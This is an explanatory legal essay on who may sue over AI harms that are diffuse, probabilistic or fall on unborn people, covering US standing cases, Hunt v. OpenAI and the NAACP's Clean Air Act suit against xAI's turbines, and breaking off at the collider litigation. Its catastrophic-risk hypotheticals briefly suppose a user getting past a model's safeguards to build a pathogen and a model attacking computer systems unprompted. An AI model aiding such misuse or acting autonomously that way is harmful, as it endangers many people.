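# Who can legally challenge AI harms that fall on diffuse or future populations

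## What it takes to bring a case, and why these harms fit badly

Standing is the rule that determines whether a particular person or body may bring a particular claim before a court. Most legal systems grant it readily to people whom an act has hurt, or soon will hurt, in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. Many of the harms people fear from artificial intelligence (AI) do not meet this condition. A scoring system may cost each of several million people a few dollars. A new model may carry a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. A decision about how much control to hand to machines may matter most to people born after 2100. Claimants have begun to test whether courts will hear such cases. In November 2026, four American non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from developing or deploying new models, according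 to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

Private lawsuits are only one way to contest such a decision. Public officials can sue in the public's name, approved bodies can sue for consumers, watchdogs take complaints, and a few countries appoint someone to speak for future generations. Most of these routes make up for some limit of private lawsuits.

### Standing, cause of action, proof and remedy

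A claimant with standing must still meet three separate requirements. The claimant needs a cause of action, which is a legal rule that entitles someone to a remedy if it is broken. The claimant must also prove that the defendant broke the rule and so caused the harm. Finally, the court must have the power to give a remedy, such as money or an order to stop.

*Davis v. Passman* (1979) shows how standing, cause of action and remedy differ. In 1974 Congressman Otto Passman dismissed Shirley Davis, a deputy administrative assistant, writing that she was able and energetic but that the post needed a man. A federal appeals court accepted that the Constitution gave Davis a right to be free of such discrimination, but rejected her suit because it found no rule that let her sue over it. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority,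 found that Davis had standing because she had personally lost her job. He then asked whether she had a cause of action, which depends on whether people in her position may use the courts to enforce the right, not on how badly the defendant hurt them. He decided that she did, and then considered what a court could do for her. Passman had left Congress by then, so Davis could not get her job back, and money was the only remedy left. The Supreme Court has since become very reluctant to infer new constitutional claims for damages, but American courts still treat the three questions as separate.

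Brennan also gave an example of people with a real stake but no cause of action. Congress had set up a corporation to protect investors, but the investors could not sue to make it spend its funds on them. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, could. A legislature could write an AI safety statute the same way, requiring developers to test their models and letting only a regulator enforce that requirement. Someone badly injured by an untested model would then have standing but no claim under that statute.

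Proof gets harder as more parties contribute to a harm. In his lecture *Climate change and the future of tort law*, Lord Sales (2025), a serving justice of the UK Supreme Court, discusses a New Zealand case in which a Māori elder named Smith sued six of the country's largest greenhouse gas emitters. His main claim was in public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that Smith lacked standing, because climate change hurts everybody, and that he could not show causation. The country's Supreme Court disagreed on both points in 2024. It held that Smith had standing because rising seas were especially likely to damage coastal fishing and cultural sites in which he had an interest. On causation, Smith conceded that the damage would have happened without the six companies, but argued that a material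 contribution was enough, relying on nineteenth-century English cases about polluted air and water. The court found this argument tenable and let the claim go to trial without deciding whether the argument was correct.

AI harms are also hard for courts to remedy. A judge who orders a company to stop training a model has to define what counts as training and find a way to check that the company has complied. An order against one developer may still leave the danger in place if its rivals continue.

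Sometimes a contract ends the case before these questions come up. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) reviewed 559 US federal court opinions involving AI and found that defendants repeatedly relied on arbitration clauses, which send a dispute to a private decision-maker, and on arguments about standing and the court's power over the defendant.

### Public bodies and private companies

What a claimant must show depends largely on whom they want to challenge. If it is a public body, they can seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the body acted lawfully. The court considers whether the body had the power to make the decision, followed the right procedure and weighed what the law required it to weigh. If it did not, the court can usually cancel the decision and make the body decide again. The claimant does not have to show the sort of damage that a claim for compensation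 requires.

Judicial review can also address long-term harms if a legislature has already set duties concerning them. Sales points to Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, which obliges the government to reach net zero emissions by 2050 and to set interim carbon budgets. Campaigners have had some success in court over those duties. Sales contrasts this with the absence of climate cases in English tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and nuisance and is conventionally seen as "primarily backwards looking".

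A company's internal decision to train a model usually gives a court no public decision to review. California and the European Union now make frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, document how they handle severe risks, but neither requires a public authority to approve a training run. A challenger therefore has to base the case on a private wrong, such as negligence, nuisance, breach of contract or a breach of consumer law. Judicial review applies only where a public body is involved, for instance by buying a system for a welfare office or approving a data centre. This excludes many disputes, because companies make most of the decisions that end in litigation. Excluding opinions about the use of AI in legal proceedings, Yu and Hutson counted corporations as defendants in 77% of the opinions and government entities in 7%.

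### Diffuse, probabilistic and future harm

*A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on accountability for algorithms, describes algorithmic and privacy harms as "diffuse, speculative, and downstream". Each of these features can occur without the others, though people often conflate them, and each causes a claim to fail a different part of the ordinary test.

A harm is diffuse when it spreads over so many people that each bears little, or that nobody bears a distinctive share. It can be certain and already complete, as when a bank overcharges every customer by one cent. Diffuse harm has long made standing hard to establish. English law normally left public nuisance to the Attorney General, the Crown's chief law officer, who sued on behalf of the community. From 1536 a member of the public could sue too, but only by showing particular damage beyond what everyone else had suffered.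 New Zealand's Court of Appeal applied this rule against Smith. The bank's customers have a stronger legal position because each has lost money, but hardly anyone will pay a lawyer to recover a cent.

Probabilistic harm may or may not happen, so only the risk exists today. It need not be diffuse. A badly built dam above a single farmhouse, for example, threatens one family. Negligence typically requires actual damage, as Yu and Hutson note, so a near miss gives nobody a claim. US federal courts require "injury in fact", meaning concrete and personal harm that is actual or imminent, and *A relationship and not a thing* reports that fear of harm does not meet that standard. A claimant can sometimes ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, before the damage occurs. The dispute is then about how likely and how imminent the damage is.

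Even a future harm that is certain and concentrated may have no claimant. Suppose buried waste will definitely reach one village's wells in two hundred years. The people it will harm are not yet born, so they cannot instruct a lawyer, and a company ordered to pay damages today would have nobody to pay. Living people who will suffer harm in thirty years face a different obstacle, the requirement that harm be imminent.

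Because the obstacles differ, removing one can leave the others in place. Pooling a million small claims helps customers sue the bank that overcharged them, but it doesn't help anyone challenge a risk that has not materialised. Appointing a lawyer for people not yet born provides a claimant, but that claimant still needs a cause of action.

AI litigation roughly fits this picture. Yu and Hutson compared the court opinions they had collected with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and failures. About 26% of the incidents concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and another 8.5% concerned disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Neither group clearly matched a topic in the litigation. Yu and Hutson also found no cases for "safety and certification", a category in an earlier scheme they drew on. Discrimination accounted for about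 15% of incidents and 4% of opinions. Intellectual property, where the loss has an identifiable owner, accounted for 135 opinions and had almost no parallel among the incidents.

The comparison is rough. One coder matched the incident labels to the legal topics. The search excluded state courts and could have missed opinions that used "algorithm" instead of "artificial intelligence". Some incidents are probably too recent to have produced a ruling. Even so, these limitations probably don't explain the whole gap.

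### Harm to society as a whole

The obstacles so far concern who bears a loss and when. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, argued that some losses do not belong to particular people. Smuha treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and sorts harms by whose interest is set back. If a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against one person of colour, that is individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the affected group. Societal harm sets back an interest of society at large. People of every skin colour, including those the system never scans, have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

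Her other examples are the targeted manipulation of voters and the use of AI in public administration. Manipulating some voters damages an election even for people whom nobody tried to manipulate. Officials who use AI may lack the knowledge to judge whether its output is justified, and so become less accountable for the legality of their decisions. That weakens the rule of law even for people who never deal with those officials.

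Societal harm may not be a separate kind of harm. Individuals have an interest in living in an equal society, and perhaps the societal harm is just the sum of the harms to each of them. Whether it is makes little difference to standing, because a court that asks what sets the claimant apart will turn away someone who relies on an interest that everyone shares equally. The distinction between collective and societal harm does matter for group lawsuits, which can add up the members' individual claims when the harm is collective but have no such claims to add when it is purely societal.

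Smuha also explains why individual rights often fail to protect society even when someone holds them. AI systems are opaque, so people may not know or be able to prove that a system has wronged them (she calls this the knowledge gap problem). Their loss may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge (the threshold problem). They may also consent to a practice in return for a service, even though the consequences fall on others (the egocentrism problem). Societal harm also tends to appear late and to build up from many uses by many organisations, so no single use looks like the cause.

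Smuha's model for a response is European Union environmental law. EU legislators recognised early that clean air is a common interest, and that its protection should not depend on an individual being willing to sue. Projects likely to have significant environmental effects need an impact assessment before approval, and the public can comment on it. The European Environment Agency gathers and publishes independent information. The Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, gives the public rights to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. Smuha presents all three rights as available without proof of individual harm, which slightly overstates the right to go to court, since the treaty lets states set conditions on who may sue.

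For AI she proposed published impact assessments, a monitoring body, and a right for any member of society to challenge public decisions that skip the required steps. By those standards, the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act did well on public enforcement but badly on participation. It gave citizens and civil society groups no right to complain to the regulator, although the final Act added one.

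The right to go to court that Smuha proposed applies to public decisions. She wrote only that lawmakers should explore extending such rights to private settings, with social media platforms as her example. A company training an AI model in its own data centre is even further removed from public decision-making. She also concedes that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than oil spills and air pollution. The chance that a given AI model will cause a catastrophe is harder still to measure.

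### Three test cases and four questions

Three hypothetical cases make it possible to compare the routes.

In case A, a company's scoring system sets prices slightly too high for five million people. Each person loses about $20 a year, and together they lose about $100 million a year. The harm is already happening, but few of the victims know about it and none would sue alone.

In case B, a frontier developer decides to train or release a model that has a small chance of causing mass harm, for example through an engineered disease. No harm has occurred yet, and nobody can state the probability with confidence. ABC News reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. But that estimate covers AI as a whole, and a court hearing case B would want to know the risk from this particular model.

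Case C is a decision whose main losses fall on people not yet born. For example, a government or company might give AI systems a role in running essential institutions, and later generations could not take that role back. People alive at the time may notice little, or even benefit.

For each route, we can ask who may use it, against whom, on what showing of harm, and what the court or official can order. In a negligence suit, a person who has suffered damage sues whoever carelessly caused it. The claimant must prove actual damage and causation, and the court usually orders compensation. Case A is weak because the sums are tiny and negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss. Case B cannot succeed until the disaster happens, and by then the developer may be unable to pay for it. Case C fails because it has no claimant.

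Judicial review, by contrast, can be brought only against a public body. The challenger needs some recognised interest in the body's decision and must show that the decision was unlawful. The court can then cancel it or send it back. Judicial review would be available in case A if a public agency used the scores, and in case B if the developer needed an official's permission. It could be available in case C where a legislature has put a long-term duty on the government, as the British Parliament did for carbon emissions.

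## Suing in United States federal courts

Federal courts apply an unusually strict standing rule. Article III of the Constitution gives them power over "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court reads those words to mean that every claimant needs a personal stake in the outcome. The claimant must show an injury in fact, causation (the injury is fairly traceable to what the defendant did) and redressability (the order sought would probably cure or prevent the injury). State-law claims brought in federal court must meet the same test, and Congress cannot waive the injury requirement.

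### The three-part test

The Supreme Court gave the test its modern form in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before funding projects that may threaten rare animals. A conservation group sued after the Interior Department decided that this duty did not cover projects in foreign countries. Two of the group's members had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka, where American agencies supported such projects, and said they meant to return to look for crocodiles, elephants and leopards. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, held that "some day" intentions without concrete plans did not show an actual or imminent injury. Scalia and three colleagues also doubted that winning would help, partly because the United States supplied only a fraction of the money and the projects might go ahead without it.

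In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Court considered whether a breach of a statute is enough of an injury to sue over. A people-search website had published a profile of Thomas Robins that wrongly described him as a well-off married father with a graduate degree, and he sued under a federal statute on consumer reports. The Court held that an injury must be both personal and concrete, meaning real and not abstract. A company that publishes the wrong postcode for someone, for example, may break the statute without hurting anyone. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court, which found that Robins's injury was concrete.

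*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied that rule to an automated matching system. The credit bureau TransUnion compared people's first and last names, and no other information, with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and put an alert on the credit file of anyone whose name matched. A class of 8,185 people with false alerts sued. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose misleading reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could claim damages for the false alerts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote, "No concrete harm, no standing," and compared the other 6,332 files to a defamatory letter that its writer never sends. A serious and imminent risk that TransUnion would send those reports might have supported an injunction, but not damages.

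The concreteness rule has already ended one suit over AI training. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet accused OpenAI of removing copyright information from their articles before training ChatGPT on them, but Judge Colleen McMahon found no concrete injury (JURIST, *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI*, 2024). Another judge in the same New York court later found that The Intercept had standing to bring a similar claim, so it is unsettled whether such claims satisfy the rule.

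In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the agency's decisions to make the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. They did not prescribe the drug, and the Court unanimously found the links between the looser rules and any injury to the doctors too speculative. The doctors' associations also claimed injury from the money they had spent on studies and campaigns, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". An AI safety charity whose only loss is the cost of opposing a model would probably fail for the same reason. Kavanaugh also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue, because some disputes belong to the political process.

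### *Hunt v. OpenAI*

In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii applied the test to the general dangers of AI. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate living in Hawaii, represented himself and in May 2025 asked the court to bar OpenAI's products from the state until the company demonstrated "comprehensive safety measures". In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt called this a pause rather than a permanent ban. All his claims rested on Hawaii law: public nuisance, defective design, failure to warn, negligent design, and the public trust doctrine, which obliges the state to conserve natural resources.

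Judge Jill Otake dismissed the complaint on 17 September 2025. She quoted Hunt's claims that professional jobs "could face significant disruption", that tourism "faces potential disruption" and that AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian cultural knowledge. Otake found these harms too speculative to meet the Supreme Court's requirement that a threatened injury be "certainly impending", and too general to be concrete. Hunt also had not shown that they would affect him differently from any other resident.

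Hunt answered this last point by citing his expertise, arguing that Hawaii's Supreme Court accepts technical knowledge and long involvement in an issue as a basis for standing. Otake replied that federal courts apply a stricter rule. She cited *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which a computer professional challenged American plans for launching nuclear missiles on a computer's warning. The appeals court called his professional insight irrelevant without a personal stake. The Supreme Court had similarly turned away the Sierra Club in 1972, when the club relied on its long concern for nature rather than on any member's use of the valley it wanted to protect.

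Otake treated causation and redressability together, but her reasons concern redressability. OpenAI argued that other companies would keep offering AI systems in Hawaii whatever the court ordered. Hunt pointed to OpenAI's dominant market position and to *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases even though many other countries also emitted them. Otake sided with OpenAI because Hunt had not explained how banning one company would solve the problems he described when comparable systems would remain, and because *Massachusetts* had relied on a right to sue that Congress had created.

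The "other companies would continue" objection was strong against Hunt because most of his harms came from AI in general. An employer who lost access to ChatGPT could replace the same workers with a rival's model. The objection would be much weaker if a defect in one company's product injured the claimant, since an order against that company would remove the source of the injury. Claimants can also sue several companies at once, as the non-profits in San Francisco did in November 2026, though foreign developers and models that anyone can download would remain.

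Otake let Hunt rewrite every claim except the public trust claim, which she permanently dismissed because that doctrine binds the state and its agencies, not a private company. *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that Hunt then filed an amended complaint and a new request for an immediate order. OpenAI replied that the harms were still only potential and that an order against it alone would not cure them, according to *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025). Neither report records a decision on the new complaint.

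Otake also cited *Cousart v. OpenAI*, which a federal judge in California dismissed in May 2024. Mealey's *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder* (2024) describes it as a class complaint over the training of AI, with claims under California's unfair competition law and other state laws. According to a news report on ciplawyer.cn (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria complained of irrelevant asides, including more than three pages about copyright in a suit with no copyright claim. He wrote that AI might well give rise to grave concerns for society, but that the claimants were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". His main objection was to a long and unfocused complaint, so *Cousart* is a weaker precedent on standing than *Hunt*, although people often quote his remark as if it were a ruling on who may sue over AI risk.

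### What Congress can change

Congress can create new rights whose breach counts as an injury, and it can relax parts of the standing test for people who already have something at stake. In *Lujan*, Scalia gave the example of a federal agency that licenses a dam without preparing the legally required environmental study. A person living next to the site can sue over the missing study, even though they cannot prove that it would have changed the decision and the dam will take years to build. People who live at the other end of the country cannot sue, because the dam does not threaten any concrete interest of theirs.

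*Massachusetts v. EPA* applied this idea to a global problem. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the Clean Air Act let challengers take such refusals to court. Massachusetts was losing state-owned coastline to the rising sea. The agency objected that growing emissions from China and India would outweigh anything American car rules could achieve. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that slowing the damage was enough for the state to sue, adding that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". The majority also gave weight to Massachusetts being a state, which makes the ruling less useful to an individual. Someone suing over harm from AI would need a similar statute and an agency that had failed to act under it.

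Congress can also give people a right to information. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted the commission to treat a pro-Israel lobbying organisation as a political committee, which would have required the organisation to disclose its donors and spending. Six justices held that the voters had standing because they could not obtain information that would have helped them judge candidates and that, on their reading of the statute, the organisation had to publish. Every other voter lacked the same information, but the Court held that a widely shared harm can support standing if it is concrete rather than abstract. A federal law that required AI developers to publish safety test results, and let members of the public enforce that requirement, could create standing in the same way. Claimants would probably have to explain why they needed the results, because the Court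 in *TransUnion* required some adverse effect from the missing information.

Several American environmental laws contain citizen suit provisions, which let private people enforce a statute directly against whoever breaks it. The claimants in *Lujan* relied on a provision open to "any person", but the Court held that they still had to show an injury. An association can meet this requirement if at least one of its members could have sued alone.

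### The xAI turbines

A dispute near Memphis shows how a citizen suit can work against an AI company. In its *Complaint* (2026), the civil rights organisation NAACP alleges that xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, installed 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the air permit that the Clean Air Act requires. The turbines power xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and, according to the NAACP, could emit over 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides. The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits, require pollution controls and impose a penalty for each day of violation.

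The complaint follows the three-part test closely. One member is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines, breathes their exhaust and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A couple five and a half miles away use their garden gazebo less and invite relatives over less often because one spouse has been to hospital with respiratory problems. To show redressability, the NAACP states that less pollution would reduce the worries of each of these members and let them enjoy being outdoors more. Hunt, by contrast, had written about Hawaii's economy and culture and said little about how OpenAI's products would affect him.

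The Act requires advance notice to the polluter, the state and the EPA, and it blocks the suit if the government is already prosecuting the violation diligently. The NAACP gave notice in February 2026 and sued in April. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, although the government was not itself prosecuting xAI. *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, says this is the first time the United States has tried this in a citizen suit against a private defendant. The department relied on national security, citing the government's use of Grok. It also claimed that the executive must keep "its primacy over the enforcement of federal law", in a filing quoted in E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*.

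Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but could not end it alone. She saw no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would let the government do so, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from Earthjustice, one of the organisations representing the NAACP. Days later the government filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the suit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

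On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. The company argued that the turbines were "mobile" because they sat on trailers, and that Mississippi's regulator had told it they needed no permit. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown accepted neither argument. She held that the NAACP had "statutory standing", according to *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Statutory standing concerns whether the Act gives the NAACP a cause of action, which is separate from the constitutional test.

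In late November 2026, Earthjustice's case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, listed the 30 October ruling as the latest step. *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that the NAACP asked in May for an injunction to halt the unpermitted pollution while the case continues, but Earthjustice's page listed no ruling on that request. Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law. Any appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, which has recently examined standing in environmental citizen suits closely, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

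If the NAACP wins, xAI may lose electricity for its data centre. The suit cannot restrict how the company trains Grok or what Grok does, because the Clean Air Act regulates only the pollution. A citizen suit over a dangerous model would need a federal statute that imposed duties on the developer.

### Is the strict test justified?

Defenders of the strict test argue that it keeps judges out of decisions that belong to elected officials. Scalia argued in 1983, before he joined the Supreme Court, that courts should protect individuals and minorities against the majority, while people with a complaint that everyone shares can take it to the voters. In *Lujan* he added that the Constitution makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are carried out, and that judges would take over that responsibility if Congress could let anyone sue over any unlawful act by an agency.

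The argument has some force in a case like Hunt's. A single judge would have had to decide which safety measures were good enough for a whole state, after hearing from one resident and one company. OpenAI also argued that the dispute was a political question unfit for any court, but Otake did not need to decide that point.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied in 1992 that history does not support the injury requirement. English and early American law let uninjured strangers sue over some offences and keep part of the penalty. Sunstein also pointed out that a court overrules elected officials when it refuses to hear a suit that Congress has authorised. Justice Clarence Thomas, a conservative, also drew on history in his *TransUnion* dissent, which the Court's three liberal justices joined. He argued that people could traditionally sue over a breach of their own rights without proving any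 further harm.

Scalia's advice to go to the voters also works poorly for some of the harms people fear from AI. When millions of people each lose a little, few will organise, while the company that gains has a strong reason to lobby. People not yet born cannot vote. These are reasons for Congress to let more people sue, but they do not settle how a judge should rule when Congress has not done so.

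The Justice Department's argument against the NAACP would restrict private suits further than *Lujan* did. Under *Lujan*, the nurse in Southaven can sue because she has an injury. The government argues that its own decision not to enforce the Act should prevent even her from suing. Brown answered that citizen claimants "sue on their own behalf" and so do not exercise the government's power. One difficulty with that answer is that civil penalties go mainly to the US Treasury, though the Supreme Court held in 2000 that they still help neighbours by deterring further pollution. Scalia dissented, objecting that such suits turn "over to private citizens the function of enforcing the law" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The Harvard law professor Richard Lazarus told Fortune that the present Court is closer to Scalia's views than it was in his lifetime, so Brown's ruling may not survive if the case reaches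 the Supreme Court.

### The test cases in federal court

Case A, the scoring system that overcharges millions of people, meets the constitutional test. Lost money is a concrete injury however small the sum, the company caused it, and damages would repair it. Under *TransUnion*, anyone whose score was too high but who never paid a higher price would lack standing. The customers would have to sue as a class, since federal courts hear state-law disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, or more than $5 million in total for a class action.

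Case B, the model with a small chance of causing mass harm, fails mainly on imminence. The number of people at risk matters less than *Hunt* might suggest. Dying in an epidemic is a concrete and personal injury even if millions of others face it too, and the Court in *Akins* gave mass injuries as an example of a widely shared harm that people can still sue over. But the claimant would have to show that this model made such an epidemic likely enough and near enough, which nobody can yet do with confidence. As for redressability, an injunction would remove the danger if only this developer's model could help someone make the disease, but the court might conclude that it would achieve little if rivals were about to release equally capable models.

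A federal statute requiring safety tests before release, with a private right to enforce it, would help a claimant show imminence and redressability, as in Scalia's example of the dam. The claimant would still need a concrete interest that the release put at risk. Even then, the court might only order tests by the developer, which could then lawfully release the model.

In case C, the people who stand to lose most are not yet born, and a living claimant has to show an injury of their own. The young Americans who sued over climate change in *Juliana v. United States* could show present injuries but lost on redressability, the requirement that a court be able to remedy the injury. A narrower claim might succeed if a federal agency gave AI systems control of an essential service without first doing a study that the law required. Someone who depended on that service could sue over the missing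 study, and could object that the agency had not examined effects a century away. The court could suspend the decision until the agency had done the study, but the agency could then make the same decision again.

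## How likely and how near a harm must be

A person who sues before any harm has occurred must convince the court that it will occur, or at least that the chance is too high to ignore. Courts seldom put a number on that chance. They use phrases such as "certainly impending", "substantial risk" and "imminent", and judges can disagree about whether the same danger is too speculative. One American court accepted a 1 in 200,000 risk of skin cancer as grounds to sue, but two years later turned away a group that claimed a larger risk of death.

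### "Certainly impending" and "substantial risk"

The U.S. Supreme Court repeatedly used the stricter phrase, "certainly impending", in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a statute that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They often spoke to such people, and argued that the government was reasonably likely to intercept their own calls and emails. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a reasonable likelihood was not enough and that a threatened injury must be certainly impending. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion listed five things that would all have to happen for the claimants to be harmed: the government would have to target their contacts, use this statute rather than another power, get a special court's approval, succeed in the interception, and catch a conversation with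 one of the claimants.

The likelihood of a predicted harm falls quickly as the number of steps leading to it grows. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following the one before, the chance of all five is only about 33%.

The claimants had also spent money on precautions, such as travelling to talk to people in person. Alito replied that they could not "manufacture standing merely by inflicting harm on themselves". Someone who stockpiles masks because they fear an AI-assisted epidemic could not use that spending to establish standing either.

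In a footnote, Alito conceded that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead of literal certainty. He left open whether the two standards differ, because these claimants failed both. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a unanimous Court treated either as sufficient. An anti-abortion group wanted to repeat an accusation that had already brought it before Ohio's elections commission, under a law against false campaign statements. The earlier proceedings made the threat of new ones credible. The looser wording helps claimants with that sort of history, but the Court has never said what probability counts as substantial. In *Hunt*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii relied on the stricter wording from *Clapper*.

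Harm in Case B, the model with a small chance of causing mass harm, also depends on a chain of events. Someone would have to obtain the model, get past its safeguards, decide to make a pathogen and succeed in the laboratory, and the disease would have to reach the claimant. Several of these steps depend on strangers, and the Court in *Clapper* was especially reluctant to guess at the choices of "independent actors". A model that attacked computer systems without anyone instructing it to would involve fewer such choices, so a court might find that harm easier to trace to the developer.

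### Small risks to many people

The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) hears many challenges to government agencies and has gone furthest in using numerical estimates of harm. Its decision in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The EPA had exempted some uses from a general ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with nearly 500,000 members, argued that the exemptions were too generous. Its expert expected the new production to cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

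The judges at first dismissed the case. Using yearly risks, they calculated that the first resulting death among the group's members would take about 12,000 years. They changed their minds when the EPA's own expert explained that lifetime risks made more sense, although the pesticide was no more dangerous than before. Over a lifetime, each person's added chance of nonfatal skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 by the industry's estimate and 1 in 129,000 by the EPA's. The court inferred that two to four members would fall ill, and held that this was enough for standing. It did not decide whether courts should use numbers in this way, and NRDC later lost the case on other grounds.

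The same court soon became stricter. In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a consumer group with 130,000 members challenged a rule on tyre-pressure warnings in new cars, claiming that a tougher rule would prevent several hundred injuries to Americans each year. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, accepted that a car crash is a concrete and personal injury however many people suffer one. But he reasoned that nobody could say who would crash or when, and that each member's claim was still remote even when added to 130,000 others like it. He also worried that if a slight increase in risk were enough to sue, almost anybody could challenge almost any regulation, because almost every regulation leaves somebody at slightly more risk than they would like.

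Earlier decisions prevented Kavanaugh from barring such claims altogether, so he required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included. Public Citizen returned with a statistician's estimate that the added lifetime risk of death was between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000. Even the lower figure is more than twice the industry's estimate of the cancer risk in the pesticide case.

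In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the D.C. Circuit judges rejected these figures as unreliable. The statistician had included tyres that failed because of manufacturing defects. He had also counted the cars in which the group's preferred standard would give an earlier warning but ignored the 39% in which it would give a later one. The judges added that they would have refused all claims of this kind if they had only the Supreme Court's decisions to follow.

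Other appeals courts have more readily let people sue when they are directly exposed to the danger. In 2013 the Second Circuit let NRDC sue over triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, because at least one member often used soap that contained it. The group could not sue over a related chemical, triclocarban, because it had shown only that the chemical might help resistant bacteria spread. By the same reasoning, a hospital that runs its equipment with a risky AI model would have a better case than a person who fears the model's effect on society.

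### When one event would harm everyone

The inference in the pesticide case depends on the risks being independent, meaning that one member's cancer doesn't change the chance of another's. With 500,000 members and a risk of 1 in 200,000 each, the expected number of victims is 500,000 ÷ 200,000, or 2.5. The chance that every member escapes is (1 − 1/200,000) multiplied by itself 500,000 times, or about 8%, which leaves a 92% chance that at least one member falls ill.

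Suppose that an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would kill one person in ten. Each member's chance of dying from it in a given year is 1 in 10,000, twenty times the lifetime cancer risk. But the same catastrophe threatens all the members at once, so in 999 years out of 1,000 nobody dies, and in the remaining year about 50,000 members do.

| | Pesticide | Catastrophe |
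|---|---|---|
| Risk to each member | 1 in 200,000 over a lifetime | 1 in 10,000 each year |
| Expected number of members harmed | 2.5 over a lifetime | 50 each year |
| Chance that any member is harmed | about 92% over a lifetime | 0.1% each year |

The catastrophe is a much stronger case if a judge counts expected victims, but a much weaker one if the judge asks whether anyone will actually be hurt, as the court did with the pesticide.

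The Supreme Court has since made group membership less useful. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), it refused to let environmental groups rely on the statistical likelihood that a logging policy would affect some unnamed member. That rule hurts a claim like the pesticide one, because nobody can tell in advance who will get cancer. It is less of an obstacle in the catastrophe case, where every member faces the same risk, so an association can name any of them. But a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year to that member probably is not "substantial" under Kavanaugh's "very strict understanding" of the word.

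Yet one of Kavanaugh's reasons for strictness does not apply well to disasters that harm many people at once. He pointed out that people hurt in car crashes can sue the manufacturer afterwards. Compensation can work in those cases because independent accidents leave most people alive and the manufacturer solvent. After a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the population, the developer could pay only a tiny part of the damage, and the courts might not be functioning. This is a good reason to let people sue earlier when the harm would hit everyone at once, though American courts have not adopted such a rule.

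### The collider suits

Judges have already considered a technology that some people thought might destroy the world. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. CERN, the European organisation that runs it, is immune from lawsuits in Switzerland and France, so opponents looked for defendants elsewhere.

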